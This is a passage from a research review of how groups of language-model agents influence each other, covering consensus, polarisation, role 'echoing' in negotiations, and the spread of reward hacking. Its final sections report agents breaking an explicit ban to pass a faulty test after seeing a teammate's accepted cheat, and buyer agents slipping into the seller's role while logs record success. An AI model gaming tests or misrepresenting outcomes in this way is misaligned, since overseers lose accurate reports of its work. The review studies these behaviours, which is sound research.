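Here $\gamma$ is the weight on neighbours, $p$ is the default stance and $\eta$ is the strength of its pull. If all agents have equal influence overall, a group whose average starts at $m_0$ settles at an average of

$$m^* = (1-\kappa)\,m_0 + \kappa\,p, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

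A plot of final averages against starting averages has slope $1-\kappa$. A slope of 1 means that the default stance has no effect, and a slope of 0 means that it alone determines the final average.

Take three groups that start with averages of 20, 50 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a default stance of 10:

| Starting average | No pull ($\eta = 0$) | Pull of 0.2, agents ignore each other ($\gamma = 0$) | Pull of 0.2, agents listen ($\gamma = 0.6$) |
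| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 42 | 30 |
| 80 | 80 | 66 | 45 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The pull towards the default is equally strong in the last two columns, but the groups move two and a half times as far when the agents influence each other. An agent that gives weight to its neighbours' opinions gives less to its own first opinion, and the neighbours are also drifting towards the default. Influence can therefore amplify a shared bias, so the two are not simply competing explanations.

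Yang ran the test on six claims with four models. The table shows how many points the groups' average moved for three of the claims.

| Claim | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | −0.7 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −28.3 | −26.6 | −6.5 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −46.2 | −46.1 | −18.4 | −0.2 |

On the four debatable claims, no group's average moved by more than 1.5 points. On the flat Earth claim, Claude's default determined the outcome. The model answered about 2 when asked alone, and its groups started at 48 on average. A complete return to the default would have lowered that average by about 46 points, and it fell by 46.2.

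A default of 2 is almost at the end of the scale, and answers that pile up there could look like a pull toward the default. Yang therefore added facts with answers in the middle, such as the share of the Earth's surface that is water (71%). Qwen3.7-Max groups reached the right figure whether they started above or below it, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting average. In this case the groups that were really averaging agreed on a wrong number, while the default stance led to the right one, so genuine consensus is not necessarily better.

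The test has two weaknesses. Agents that never change their opinions also produce a slope of 1, so the slope shows averaging only if the opinions have also moved closer together. The rule also assumes that agents keep giving weight to their first opinion, but Yang found that the agents that moved most gave theirs almost none. Without that weight, the slope falls with every round. The 3% pull from the previous section's illustration would leave a slope of 0.89 after four rounds and 0.09 after 80, so a group that passes the test after a short discussion might fail it after a long one.

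### Measuring influence directly

The weight $\gamma$ can be measured by experiment instead of fitted. Yang holds an agent's own opinion fixed, shows the agent neighbour opinions from across the scale, and records its new answer to each. The slope of these answers against the neighbour's opinion is the coupling gain, which is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if it fully adopts the neighbour's opinion.

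The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7-Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the neighbour's opinion rises by 40 points, DeepSeek's answer rises by about 17 and Claude's by 6. Rewording the prompt made little difference. A number not attributed to anyone moved the agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion did, so the gain measures their response to information in general rather than to neighbours specifically.

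In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a high gain should bring agents close together and a low gain should leave lasting differences. In a ring, Claude agents did end slightly further apart than DeepSeek agents (6.9 points compared with 4.9). But in a complete network, Claude agents ended closer together (0.2 points compared with 3.6). Claude's gain of 0.15 should have kept about 85% of the starting differences there, so the prediction failed badly for Claude.

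The gap was far wider when six agents held a free-text discussion. Claude and GPT agents converged to within about 5 points, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents stayed 59 to 76 points apart. The model with the highest gain in pairs was among those that did not converge.

The format is part of the reason. When the neighbour gave a written argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's gain rose to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell to 0.27, which is enough to put these two in the right order. The number of neighbours also matters, since DeepSeek moved by only about 0.01 of the distance when a whole group argued in prose. In DeGroot's model and related models, each neighbour either adds to the pull or is averaged with the others, so an agent that follows one neighbour must also follow five who agree. DeepSeek's agents evidently don't behave this way, and may be responding to how united the group is.

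A gain measured with a group and in free text predicted the final spread of opinions much better, with a correlation of −0.70 across 16 models. This measure is useful but far from exact, and one Mixtral model with a high group gain did not converge at all.

### Agents compared with people

None of this shows how far people would have moved in the same discussions. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides a human baseline from 2,788 people in the United States, who discussed 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified, in 697 groups of four. Each participant gave a private opinion on a six-point scale, met the other three one at a time, then gave a private opinion again. At each meeting, both people wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes.

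The researchers then built a simulated twin of each participant. Each twin's prompt contained the participant's age, politics and other details, their first opinion and their reasons for it, and their first post. After that, the twins talked only to each other.

The human groups hardly converged, in public posts or in private opinions, while the twins moved much closer together. The twins also matched their humans less well when replying to each other than when replying to the real participants' messages, so errors accumulate during a simulated discussion. Training three small models on the human messages brought convergence closer to the human level, even on topics the models had not seen in training, but the twins still did not change their opinions the way humans do.

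The comparison shows that agents agree too easily, but not why. Twins would converge if they shared a default stance or if they gave in to whoever they were talking to, and Chuang and colleagues did not run the twins alone for comparison. They also chose topics that divide Americans, on which a few minutes with a stranger may do little to change people's minds. *Position: LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026) reviews earlier simulations and finds that most of those that measured variation also reported less of it than among people.

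### Which findings survive stricter designs

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes six conditions for simulations that claim to tell us something about human groups. The name is made up of their initials:

- Profile: agents have different backgrounds or run on different models.
- Interaction: they respond to one another, not to statistics that the researcher supplies.
- Memory: they keep and update what they have learned.
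- Minimal control: the prompt does not tell them to behave in the way under study.
- Unawareness: they cannot work out what the experiment is about.
- Realism: the researcher compares the results with data on people, not only with a theoretical model.

An audit of 576 simulations found that only 14 met all six criteria. Six current models guessed the purpose of an experiment from its instructions in 65% of cases. The same models classified about half of the prompts as steering the agents, but that figure is rough because their classifications agreed only moderately with human ones.

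The researchers also repeated five experiments under stricter conditions:

| Original finding | What changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents come to believe fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friendships and enmities fall into balanced patterns | Agents had to infer from conversation who was friends with whom | Balanced groups of three fell from 61% to 34% |
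| Messages survive repeated retelling | No instruction to be accurate | The meaning was lost faster |
| Agents follow the majority | Agents heard opinions in a discussion instead of reading a tally | They switched less often |
| A few agents collect most of the friends | Agents talked to each other instead of seeing friend counts | The pattern remained |

Only the last finding held up fully. The fake-news effect shrank, but a third of the agents still believed the story without being told to be biased. In the friendship experiment, just hiding the experiment's purpose lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points, so recognising the test affected the result here too. The majority result is relevant to the letter experiment, whose agents read a complete list of choices. Agents that had to gather the same information from a conversation might follow the majority less closely.

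These conditions are meant for claims about people. Many real populations of AI agents will consist of copies of one model, so a lack of variety isn't a flaw in a study of how such populations behave. But none of the six conditions requires researchers to run each agent alone. A simulation could have varied personas, neutral prompts and good human data, and its agents could still agree without the discussion contributing to it, as the mild Claude Opus 5 group did.

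## Groups of agents that split into camps

A default stance that all agents share pulls them together, so it can't explain why a group splits into two camps. Something else has to keep the camps apart. Agents may be prompted to resist other views, the network may keep opponents from interacting, or agents may respond to opposing arguments by moving further from them.

### Agents told to resist

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which ten GPT-3.5 agents discussed 15 topics with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Opinions were scored from −2 to 2, and two agents started at each of the five scores. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, another reacted to it, and a classifier scored the reaction.

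The agents drifted towards the accepted answer. Even when all ten began by firmly believing that global warming is a hoax, their average belief score fell from 2 to −1.3. Agents that answered repeatedly without reading any tweets drifted the same way, so the model's default stance accounts for at least part of the agreement.

The researchers then added confirmation bias to the prompt. In the strong version, they told agents to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs". The standard deviation of opinions started at 1.49, and the table shows its final value for agents that remembered everything they had read and written.

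| Confirmation bias in the prompt | Topic stated falsely | Topic stated truly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Strong | 1.24 | 1.52 |

Chuang and colleagues call the result fragmentation, but under the strong instruction, opinions mostly stayed about as spread out as they began. This is closer to the initial disagreement persisting than to the group polarising, since two equal camps at the ends of the scale would have a standard deviation of 2.1.

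Yang found the same dependence on the prompt in five newer models. The agents formed two communities, one with low starting opinions and one with high. Ordinary agents narrowed the gap between them to between 38% and 55% of its original size, while agents prompted to have a confirmation bias hardly narrowed it. The evidence that a prompt can keep agents' opinions apart is therefore strong, though it mainly shows that agents follow instructions.

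### Agents that choose their own contacts

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, gave no such instruction. Their networks had 1,000 agents each, mostly running on GPT-3.5. Every agent held one of five positions from left to right, and 40% started neutral. In each round, an agent wrote reasons for its view, decided whether to keep its current contact or meet a random new one, and tried to persuade that partner. Agents then read their contacts' messages and updated their opinions.

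The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% when the topic was party allegiance, 5.1% when it was an abortion ban, and 0.4% when it was gun control. The other agents split into a left-leaning camp and a smaller right-leaning one. By the end, 48.5% to 88.3% of interactions were within a camp, depending on the topic.

The model's default stance explains the imbalance. When Piao and colleagues paired agents that already agreed, right-leaning agents sometimes moved left after one exchange, but left-leaning agents never moved right. Some supposedly neutral agents also wrote that they strongly supported the Democrats, so part of the fall in neutrality may come from the model playing the neutral role badly.

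The researchers then told agents to check that what they wrote matched their current opinion, and to rewrite it if it didn't. The population still split, this time into two camps of about equal size. The instruction may have made agents more stubborn, but it can't have caused the split, which had already appeared without it.

The best evidence that the network matters comes from changing how agents are connected. When Piao and colleagues used a random or static network instead of letting agents choose their contacts, one camp dominated the population. Two camps survived only when agents could drop partners they disagreed with. A short communication range preserved silos in the flower experiment for a similar reason, and bounded confidence has the same effect in models without language.

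Once the camps had formed, mixing them had much less effect. After 35 rounds, letting agents hear only from moderate opponents changed opinions by about 2%. Telling agents to be open-minded reduced polarisation by 11.8%, and neutral messages from influential accounts reduced it by 8.8%.

Agents whose contacts hold similar opinions do not always become extreme. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, an early study, reported that agents in echo chambers moved to extreme stances. But Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, found that language-model agents ended up less polarised than agents following a Friedkin–Johnsen rule. In every round, their program linked each agent to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its original one. Echo chambers formed with both kinds of agent, whatever the starting network. The language-model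 agents drew closer together largely because they gave up their original positions.

### Homophily and unequal camps

Homophily is the tendency to form links with similar others. In the ship debate with 100 agents, Cau and colleagues controlled it with a number $h$ between 0 and 1. Their program adds agents to the network one at a time. When choosing a new agent's links, it gives more weight to agents that already have many links, then multiplies each weight by $h$ for agents in the new agent's camp and by $1-h$ for the rest. At $h = 0.75$, an agent in the same camp is three times as likely to get the link as an equally well-connected opponent.

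With equal camps, Llama agents moved towards agreement within about 20 rounds when $h$ was 0.25 or less, and more slowly at 0.5 and 0.75. The researchers then made the camps unequal, with 90 agents that strongly disagreed with the statement and ten that strongly agreed. The population still shifted to agreement at $h = 0$, but agents in that setting link only to the other camp, so the 90 could interact only with the ten. At $h$ between 0.25 and 0.75, most opinions stayed on the disagreeing side.

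Telling agents their neighbours' opinions had different effects on the two models. In Gemma populations with the same 90–10 split, the minority grew only at $h = 0$, where the majority's neighbours all agreed with the statement, as one would expect if agents follow their neighbours. Llama populations came to agree at every value of $h$ up to 0.75, even though most neighbours disagreed at the higher values. Conformity can't explain this, but Llama's greater readiness to accept arguments for the statement could.

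The camps largely survived at $h = 1$, though some Llama agents drifted to intermediate opinions. This drift is puzzling because, under the published rule, a debate between agents with the same opinion changes nothing, and agents in the same camp all agree if the camps are fully separated. Either a few links crossed between the camps or the program did not follow the rule.

Fairly good evidence from several designs shows that a network can preserve camps. The evidence that a network can create them comes mainly from Piao and colleagues' experiment, because Cau and colleagues placed their agents in opposed camps at the start. They also used one topic, and only one network for each level of homophily.

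### A mix of personalities

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, varied the personalities of agents on a simulated social network. In 991 simulations across six models and six contested topics, 100 agents posted and chose whom to follow. Each agent's prompt set its levels of the "Big Five" personality traits, which include openness to new ideas and agreeableness. The study varied both the average level of a trait and how much it differed between agents.

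Societies with more varied personalities had more widely spread opinions, but their agents were less segregated into like-minded groups. In uniform societies, agents mostly agreed and mostly heard from others who agreed. Which societies count as more polarised therefore depends on whether polarisation is measured by spread or by segregation.

More openness increased polarisation among disagreeable agents and reduced it among agreeable ones. The pattern also appeared in a second family of models, although the estimate for the main model depends heavily on a few data points. Societies in which opponents interacted more gave more accurate collective answers on factual tasks, so Bin Tareaf found no sign that reducing segregation makes a group less competent.

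These results do not isolate the agents' influence on one another. The prompts assign the personalities, and varied personalities could produce varied opinions without any discussion. The program that ranks posts also favours authors whose opinions are close to the reader's, which encourages some segregation in every society.

### Communities with friendly and unfriendly ties

Agents could also polarise by shifting their own opinions away from views they opposed. Yang tested for this by showing a strongly opinionated agent a neighbour on the opposite side. In all five models, the agent moved towards the neighbour or stayed where it was. Piao and colleagues had reported that contact with opponents sometimes made agents more extreme, but their agents chose their contacts, so those that met opponents may have differed from the rest.

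El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, tried to make repulsion more likely by telling agents which sources they tended to disagree with. They ran more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents running on one of four small models. The questions were 40 competition mathematics problems with two possible answers and 20 political statements such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". Each agent's prompt included a description of a person when the question was political and the solution to a different problem when it was mathematical.

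Each of the eight rounds works like this:

1. Every agent reads its messages and votes on the question five times, without reasoning first. A vote is 1 or −1, and the average is the agent's opinion.
2. It writes two sentences in support of the side that got most of its votes.
3. A program delivers this message to connected agents. It appears in their prompts under sources they tend to agree with if the tie is friendly, and under sources they tend to disagree with if the tie is unfriendly.

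Agents see only the latest messages and, as in the letter experiment, have no record of their own earlier choices.

El and colleagues describe a community by its net opinion, $n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bar{o}_i$, and its conviction, $c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bar{o}_i^2$, where $\bar{o}_i$ is agent $i$'s opinion. The second number separates a divided group from an undecided one, as in these invented groups of four:

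| Opinions | Net opinion | Conviction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | Indifference |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | Polarisation |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | Consensus |

Most communities started indifferent. Conviction then rose for all four models and both kinds of question, and the share of communities in consensus grew throughout.

The starting indifference results partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept the ones on which the agents' repeated answers varied most, because a community that already agrees has nothing to discuss. They also set the boundaries between outcomes so that each outcome covered a third of the observations for each model and question type. Readers can therefore learn something from the trend over time, but not from the overall frequency of polarisation.

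### Social pressure

To explain these changes, El and colleagues borrow a model of magnets, the Ising model. Each agent has a state $s_i$ of 1 or −1, the side that most of its votes support. A tie $J_{ij}$ is 1 if it is friendly, −1 if it is unfriendly and 0 if the agents are not connected. The total pressure in the community is

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j J_{ij}\,s_i s_j - \sum_i g_i s_i$$

where $g_i$ is agent $i$'s own leaning on the question. Pressure is low when friends agree, opponents disagree and agents follow their own leanings.

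Suppose A and B are friends, C is an opponent of both, and nobody has a leaning. The pressure is 1 if all three agree and −3 if A and B agree but C takes the other side, so this community favours a split. If B and C are friends instead, so that only A and C are opponents, no arrangement satisfies all three ties. The lowest possible pressure is then −1, and full agreement is one way to reach it.

The model's agents do not always reduce the pressure, but they are more likely to do so than not. In the version that fits best, friendly and unfriendly ties have separate weights, here written $w_F$ and $w_U$:

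$$P(s_i = 1) = \sigma\Big(w_F\sum_{\text{friends}} s_j + w_U\sum_{\text{opponents}} s_j + g_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve that described the majority force. A positive weight pulls the agent towards that neighbour's side, and a negative weight pushes it away.

### Social temperature

Social temperature, $\mathcal{T}$, measures how random these choices are. The researchers divide the total in the brackets by $\mathcal{T}$. If that total is 1, an agent chooses the favoured side 99% of the time at $\mathcal{T} = 0.2$, 73% at $\mathcal{T} = 1$ and 55% at $\mathcal{T} = 5$.

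The fitted model has $\mathcal{T} = 1$ by definition, so whether a community is "hot" or "cold" depends on how 1 compares with the critical temperature, above which random choices keep breaking up any majority or stable split. To estimate the critical temperature, El and colleagues ran the fitted model for 500 steps at each of 41 temperatures and looked for the one at which the size of the majority fluctuated most.

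The average critical temperature was above 1 for every language model and both kinds of question. Below the critical temperature, indifference is unstable, because when a few neighbours happen to agree, other agents join them. The theoretical model therefore predicts that conviction will grow, but whether a community reaches consensus or polarises depends on the agents' ties and leanings.

### Why most communities moved towards consensus

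Adding up the published coefficients gives the weight of each kind of neighbour:

| Model | Friend, mathematics | Opponent, mathematics | Friend, politics | Opponent, politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

Friends always had far more influence than opponents. In six of the eight cases, agents were drawn towards sources that the prompt said they tended to disagree with. Only GPT-4o-mini agents discussing politics were clearly repelled by opponents. Such an agent, with no leaning of its own, agrees with a statement 95% of the time if its only neighbour is a friend who agrees, and 38% of the time if its only neighbour is an opponent who agrees.

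The evidence that agents polarise through their own updates is therefore weak. The one clear case of repulsion appeared in an older model whose prompt had named the opponents.

El and colleagues conclude that unfriendly ties are too weak to hold two camps apart. This fits the networks they used, in which the ties were either all friendly or not arranged into two hostile groups. But the same weights could preserve camps if friends belonged to the same camp. For example, a Gemma agent discussing politics might have five friends in its own camp and five opponents in the other. The total in the brackets is then 5 × 0.99 − 5 × 0.20 = 3.95 in favour of its current side, so it stays there 98% of the time, even though it is slightly attracted to its opponents. The researchers note that strong leanings in opposite directions could also sustain a split.

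The fitted rule predicted agents' next states on new questions with 75–86% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. It predicted later rounds from the starting opinions alone with 61–77% accuracy. A version that ignored neighbours did little better than guessing for three of the four models, but in Probine and colleagues' discussions, ignoring neighbours barely worsened the predictions.

The choice of questions may explain much of this difference, since agents without a firm view are easier to influence. The version without neighbours had to infer each agent's leaning on an unfamiliar political statement after training on only ten others, so its failure does not show that the agents had no leanings.

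The rule also worked for newer models. In communities of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash, it predicted the next state with 82% accuracy on politics and 80% on mathematics. But the rule assumes that ties never change. The later study *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* instead lets each agent revise its estimate of how much it has in common with the others.

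### The pull of correct answers

On the mathematics problems, communities with a wrong majority switched to the right answer more often than communities with a right majority switched to a wrong one. When El and colleagues gave correct and incorrect neighbours separate weights, correct friends had more influence than incorrect ones in all four models. For Llama agents, a correct friend had a weight of 2.12 and an incorrect one 1.81. Agents also gave incorrect opponents less weight than correct ones.

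A shared leaning towards the truth could produce the same numbers. Suppose a Llama agent gives every friend a weight of 1.965 but is also pushed 0.155 towards the correct answer for each friend it hears from. A correct friend then moves it 1.965 + 0.155 = 2.12 towards the correct answer, and an incorrect friend moves it 1.965 − 0.155 = 1.81 towards the incorrect one. This is mathematically identical to giving correct friends a weight of 2.12 and incorrect friends a weight of 1.81. So correct messages may be more persuasive, or reading any message may help the model find the answer it already favours.

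Llama communities also drifted towards one of the two answer labels regardless of what it stood for. The share favouring the other label fell from 39% to 16%, although each label was correct equally often. The letter experiment avoided this problem by swapping the labels at random.

### A drift to the right on political statements

To measure political drift, the researchers used 12 statements. Agreement was the left-leaning answer to six of them and the right-leaning answer to the other six, so a habit of agreeing would cancel out. Three of the four models drifted to the right:

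| Model | Right-leaning communities, start | Right-leaning communities, end | Switched left to right | Switched right to left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | slightly under 53% | 13% | 15% |

The GPT-4o-mini communities still leaned left overall at the end, so a group's starting position does not reveal which way it will drift.

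The 480 communities per model are weaker evidence than 480 independent samples would be, because they share the same 12 statements. Each statement accounts for 8.3% of the communities, so a change on one statement could produce GPT-4o-mini's entire 7-point shift. Gemma's 21-point shift must involve at least three statements.

The direction of the drift is also the opposite of what Coppolillo and colleagues and Piao and colleagues found, and the choice of statements may again be the reason. The researchers' filter would have removed any statement that nearly every agent answers from the left, so the drift was measured only on statements about which the agents were unsure.

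## Agents that take on a partner's role or a teammate's cheating

In most of the experiments so far, agents did little except hold and explain opinions. Imitation can matter more when an agent has a job, since the agent may start working for the other side or break a rule because a teammate did.

### Two agents with opposite jobs

Agents sometimes lose track of their own role in a conversation, unlike people who pick up a partner's gestures. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one agent buy from another and looked for cases where an agent abandoned its own role and adopted its partner's, which they call echoing.

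The agents negotiated hotel bookings, car sales and industrial supplies. Each customer agent had a budget and a list of wishes, and each seller agent had stock to sell at a profit. Each agent had its own private tools and scoring rule, and saw only the other's messages. The researchers paired 22 customer configurations (models at various reasoning settings) with three seller configurations, and the 66 pairings produced more than 2,500 conversations.

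GPT-4o then read each completed conversation and judged whether any message suited the partner's role better than the speaker's. Human reviewers agreed with its judgment in 91.1% of cases. The reported sample is 150 conversations, but the published percentages fit 90, with 30 from each kind of deal. If so, the reviewers rejected 6 of the 45 cases that GPT-4o had flagged and found echoing in 2 of the 45 it had cleared. At these error rates, a measured echoing rate of 33% would correspond to a true rate of about 32%.

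The choice of judge makes a larger difference. When judging the same conversations, GPT-4o labeled 28% as containing echoing and GPT-4.1 labeled 46%. The ranking of models is therefore probably more reliable than any single percentage.

### A hotel booking

In one conversation, the customer agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the hotel's agent on GPT-4o. The hotel's agent offered to add a late checkout to Room 103 for $20, which brought the price to $160 a night. The customer agent replied as if it were the hotel's agent, rather than accepting, refusing or bargaining as a customer would. It said it had "saved that offer for you", read the details back and asked if it could help with anything else. The hotel's agent ignored the mix-up and confirmed the booking at $160.

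The customer prompt that Shekkizhar and colleagues print sets a limit of $150 a night. The agent gains a point for every dollar below the limit, loses one for every dollar above it, and gets three points for a late checkout. If those rules applied here, the room alone at $140 would have been worth 10 points and the final deal −10 + 3 = −7. The customer agent would then have accepted a deal 17 points worse than the room alone, but a log of completed bookings would record it only as a success.

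About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed task, and the researchers measured echoing only in these. Every conversation in which they found an echoing customer therefore also counts as a success by the usual standard of task completion.

Echoing can even save the customer money. A dealer's agent offered a car for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent, speaking like a salesman, said it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer's agent agreed. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that the value of deals varied widely within a single set-up, but they do not establish how much of that variation comes from echoing.

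### How often, and when

The rate ranged from about 5% to about 70%, depending on the model and the kind of deal. This table gives the range across the three kinds of deal for four of the customer models.

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |

Model size does not explain the differences, since the small Llama 3.1 8B echoed in only 11.5% of conversations. Reasoning before each reply helped little. Reasoning models averaged 32.8% and the others 37.7%, and the rate was nearly the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Where researchers could read the reasoning, models rarely checked whether a reply suited their role.

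Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the role in the prompt has less influence as the conversation gets longer. But the conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it usually began near the end, when the agents were closing the deal. Confirming a booking is the seller's job, and a model used to confirming things might slip into the seller's role at that point, however long the bargaining had lasted. Delaying the same deal by several turns would help distinguish the two explanations.

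### Why customers turn into sellers

Customer agents did most of the echoing in all three kinds of deal. If agents simply copied their partners, sellers would take on the customer's role about as often as customers took on the seller's. Companies train chat models to assist people, which is much closer to a seller's job than to a customer's. Echoing may therefore be partly a return to a default role, much as agents in the opinion experiments returned to a default stance.

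One of the supply negotiations supports this. The seller agent had said it had no details on a certain battery cell. The customer agent, running on OpenAI's o3, then sent a formal proposal to supply 100,000 of the cells at $3.20 each. It cannot have copied this offer from the seller, which had never made one.

The researchers also tried medical consultations, where echoing was rarer. It appeared in 15–18% of conversations with Gemini 2.5 models, 30% with Llama 3.1 8B and 2% with GPT-5, and not at all with the others. When it occurred, a patient agent might start interpreting its own blood-sugar readings as a doctor would. The researchers suggest that the doctor's clear authority helps keep the roles distinct.

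Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, suggest two possible causes besides training. The first is feedback. When an agent slips out of its role, the slip becomes part of the text that both agents read before their next replies. The second is how messages are labeled. Chat models learn from transcripts that mark each message as the user's or the assistant's. If a program gives two agents the same marked transcript, one of them will read its partner's words under the label it has learned to treat as its own.

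### Remedies for echoing

Clearer prompts did not eliminate echoing. The most explicit one told the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests and had no responsibility for the hotel's success, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in roughly two thirds of conversations.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also used a program that added a reminder of the agent's role to one of its earlier messages every few turns. This backfired because agents began writing the reminder into their replies, and one did so just after speaking as the hotel.

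A fixed reply format worked better. Each agent had to state its role in one field and write its message in another, and the program passed on only the message. Echoing fell to 9% among the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers did not test the Gemini models this way because of technical problems, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the overall average of about 33%, which includes them.

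Luo and Laban instead changed how the program presents the conversation to each agent. The program stores who said what, and before each reply it relabels the whole history so that the messages of the agent about to speak are marked as its own and the rest as its partner's. They tested this with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine pairings, with one agent playing a person seeking help and the other responding.

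Human annotators found echoing in 9–82% of conversations with an ordinary shared history, depending on the pairing, and in none with the relabelled history. A language-model judge flagged fewer conversations with the relabelled history in eight of the nine pairings, but it still flagged 3–24% of the relabelled conversations.

The same change might not help the sales agents. The code that Shekkizhar and colleagues published for their reminders looks for an agent's own messages under the assistant label, so the histories were apparently already written from each agent's point of view, yet the agents still echoed. Correct labels seem to remove one cause of echoing but not the models' tendency to fall into the assistant's role.

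### A teammate's cheat in the shared record

Agents can also pick up misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that exploit a flaw in the grading to pass. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete and forbade them to get around the tests. An agent cheated if it broke that ban to pass the faulty test.

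Vaid registered the plans for all 17 experiments in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four fifths of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of Luna agents cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, which marked each entry as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

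A single accepted cheat in the record was usually enough for an agent to cheat too. The next table shows the share of agents that cheated for each number of accepted cheats.

| Model | None | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna agents cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in view, probably because of one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. In another experiment with no teammate's work to copy, 30 of 68 Luna agents cheated when the instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated when they didn't.

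Not every model was susceptible. With an accepted cheat in view, all 84 agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test.

### Permission, example or imitation

Vaid argues that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. Some experiments tested this by showing agents the same cheat and changing only the record's description of it. When the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%.

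Seeing a teammate's cheat seems to influence agents more than seeing that the cheat was approved. About 6% of Luna team agents cheated when they saw no cheat and no mention of acceptance. The share was 64% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat without any sign of approval, and 96% among those that saw one with approval. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. Rejecting the cheat did not eliminate its influence. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

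Agents also copy cheating that is presented as their own. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Most of this contagion is therefore a response to an example in the text, and the effect is slightly larger when the example is someone else's.

### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

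Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

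Imitation cannot account for all of the cheating. Only six of the 191 agents that were free to choose (about 3%) were neighbours of the planted cheater, yet 11% cheated in the first round. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail also leads agents to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates whose code had failed, and no cheating, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

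The gap between 44% and 2% is also weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records. By the later rounds, an agent's cheating neighbour might have copied the cheat from that same agent. In the planted-record experiments, Vaid chose the records each agent saw, so the agent could not have influenced them.

Warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, but were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record marked the cheat as accepted.

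The spread also depends on the task. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Two copies of one model with nothing to do

Conversations without a task show what agents reinforce in each other. For the system card of Claude Opus 4, a safety report published in May 2025, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and told them they could talk about anything. In 90–100% of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to effusive thanks and, by turn 30, mostly to spiritual themes, sometimes sending only emoji or falling silent. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation across 200 such conversations.

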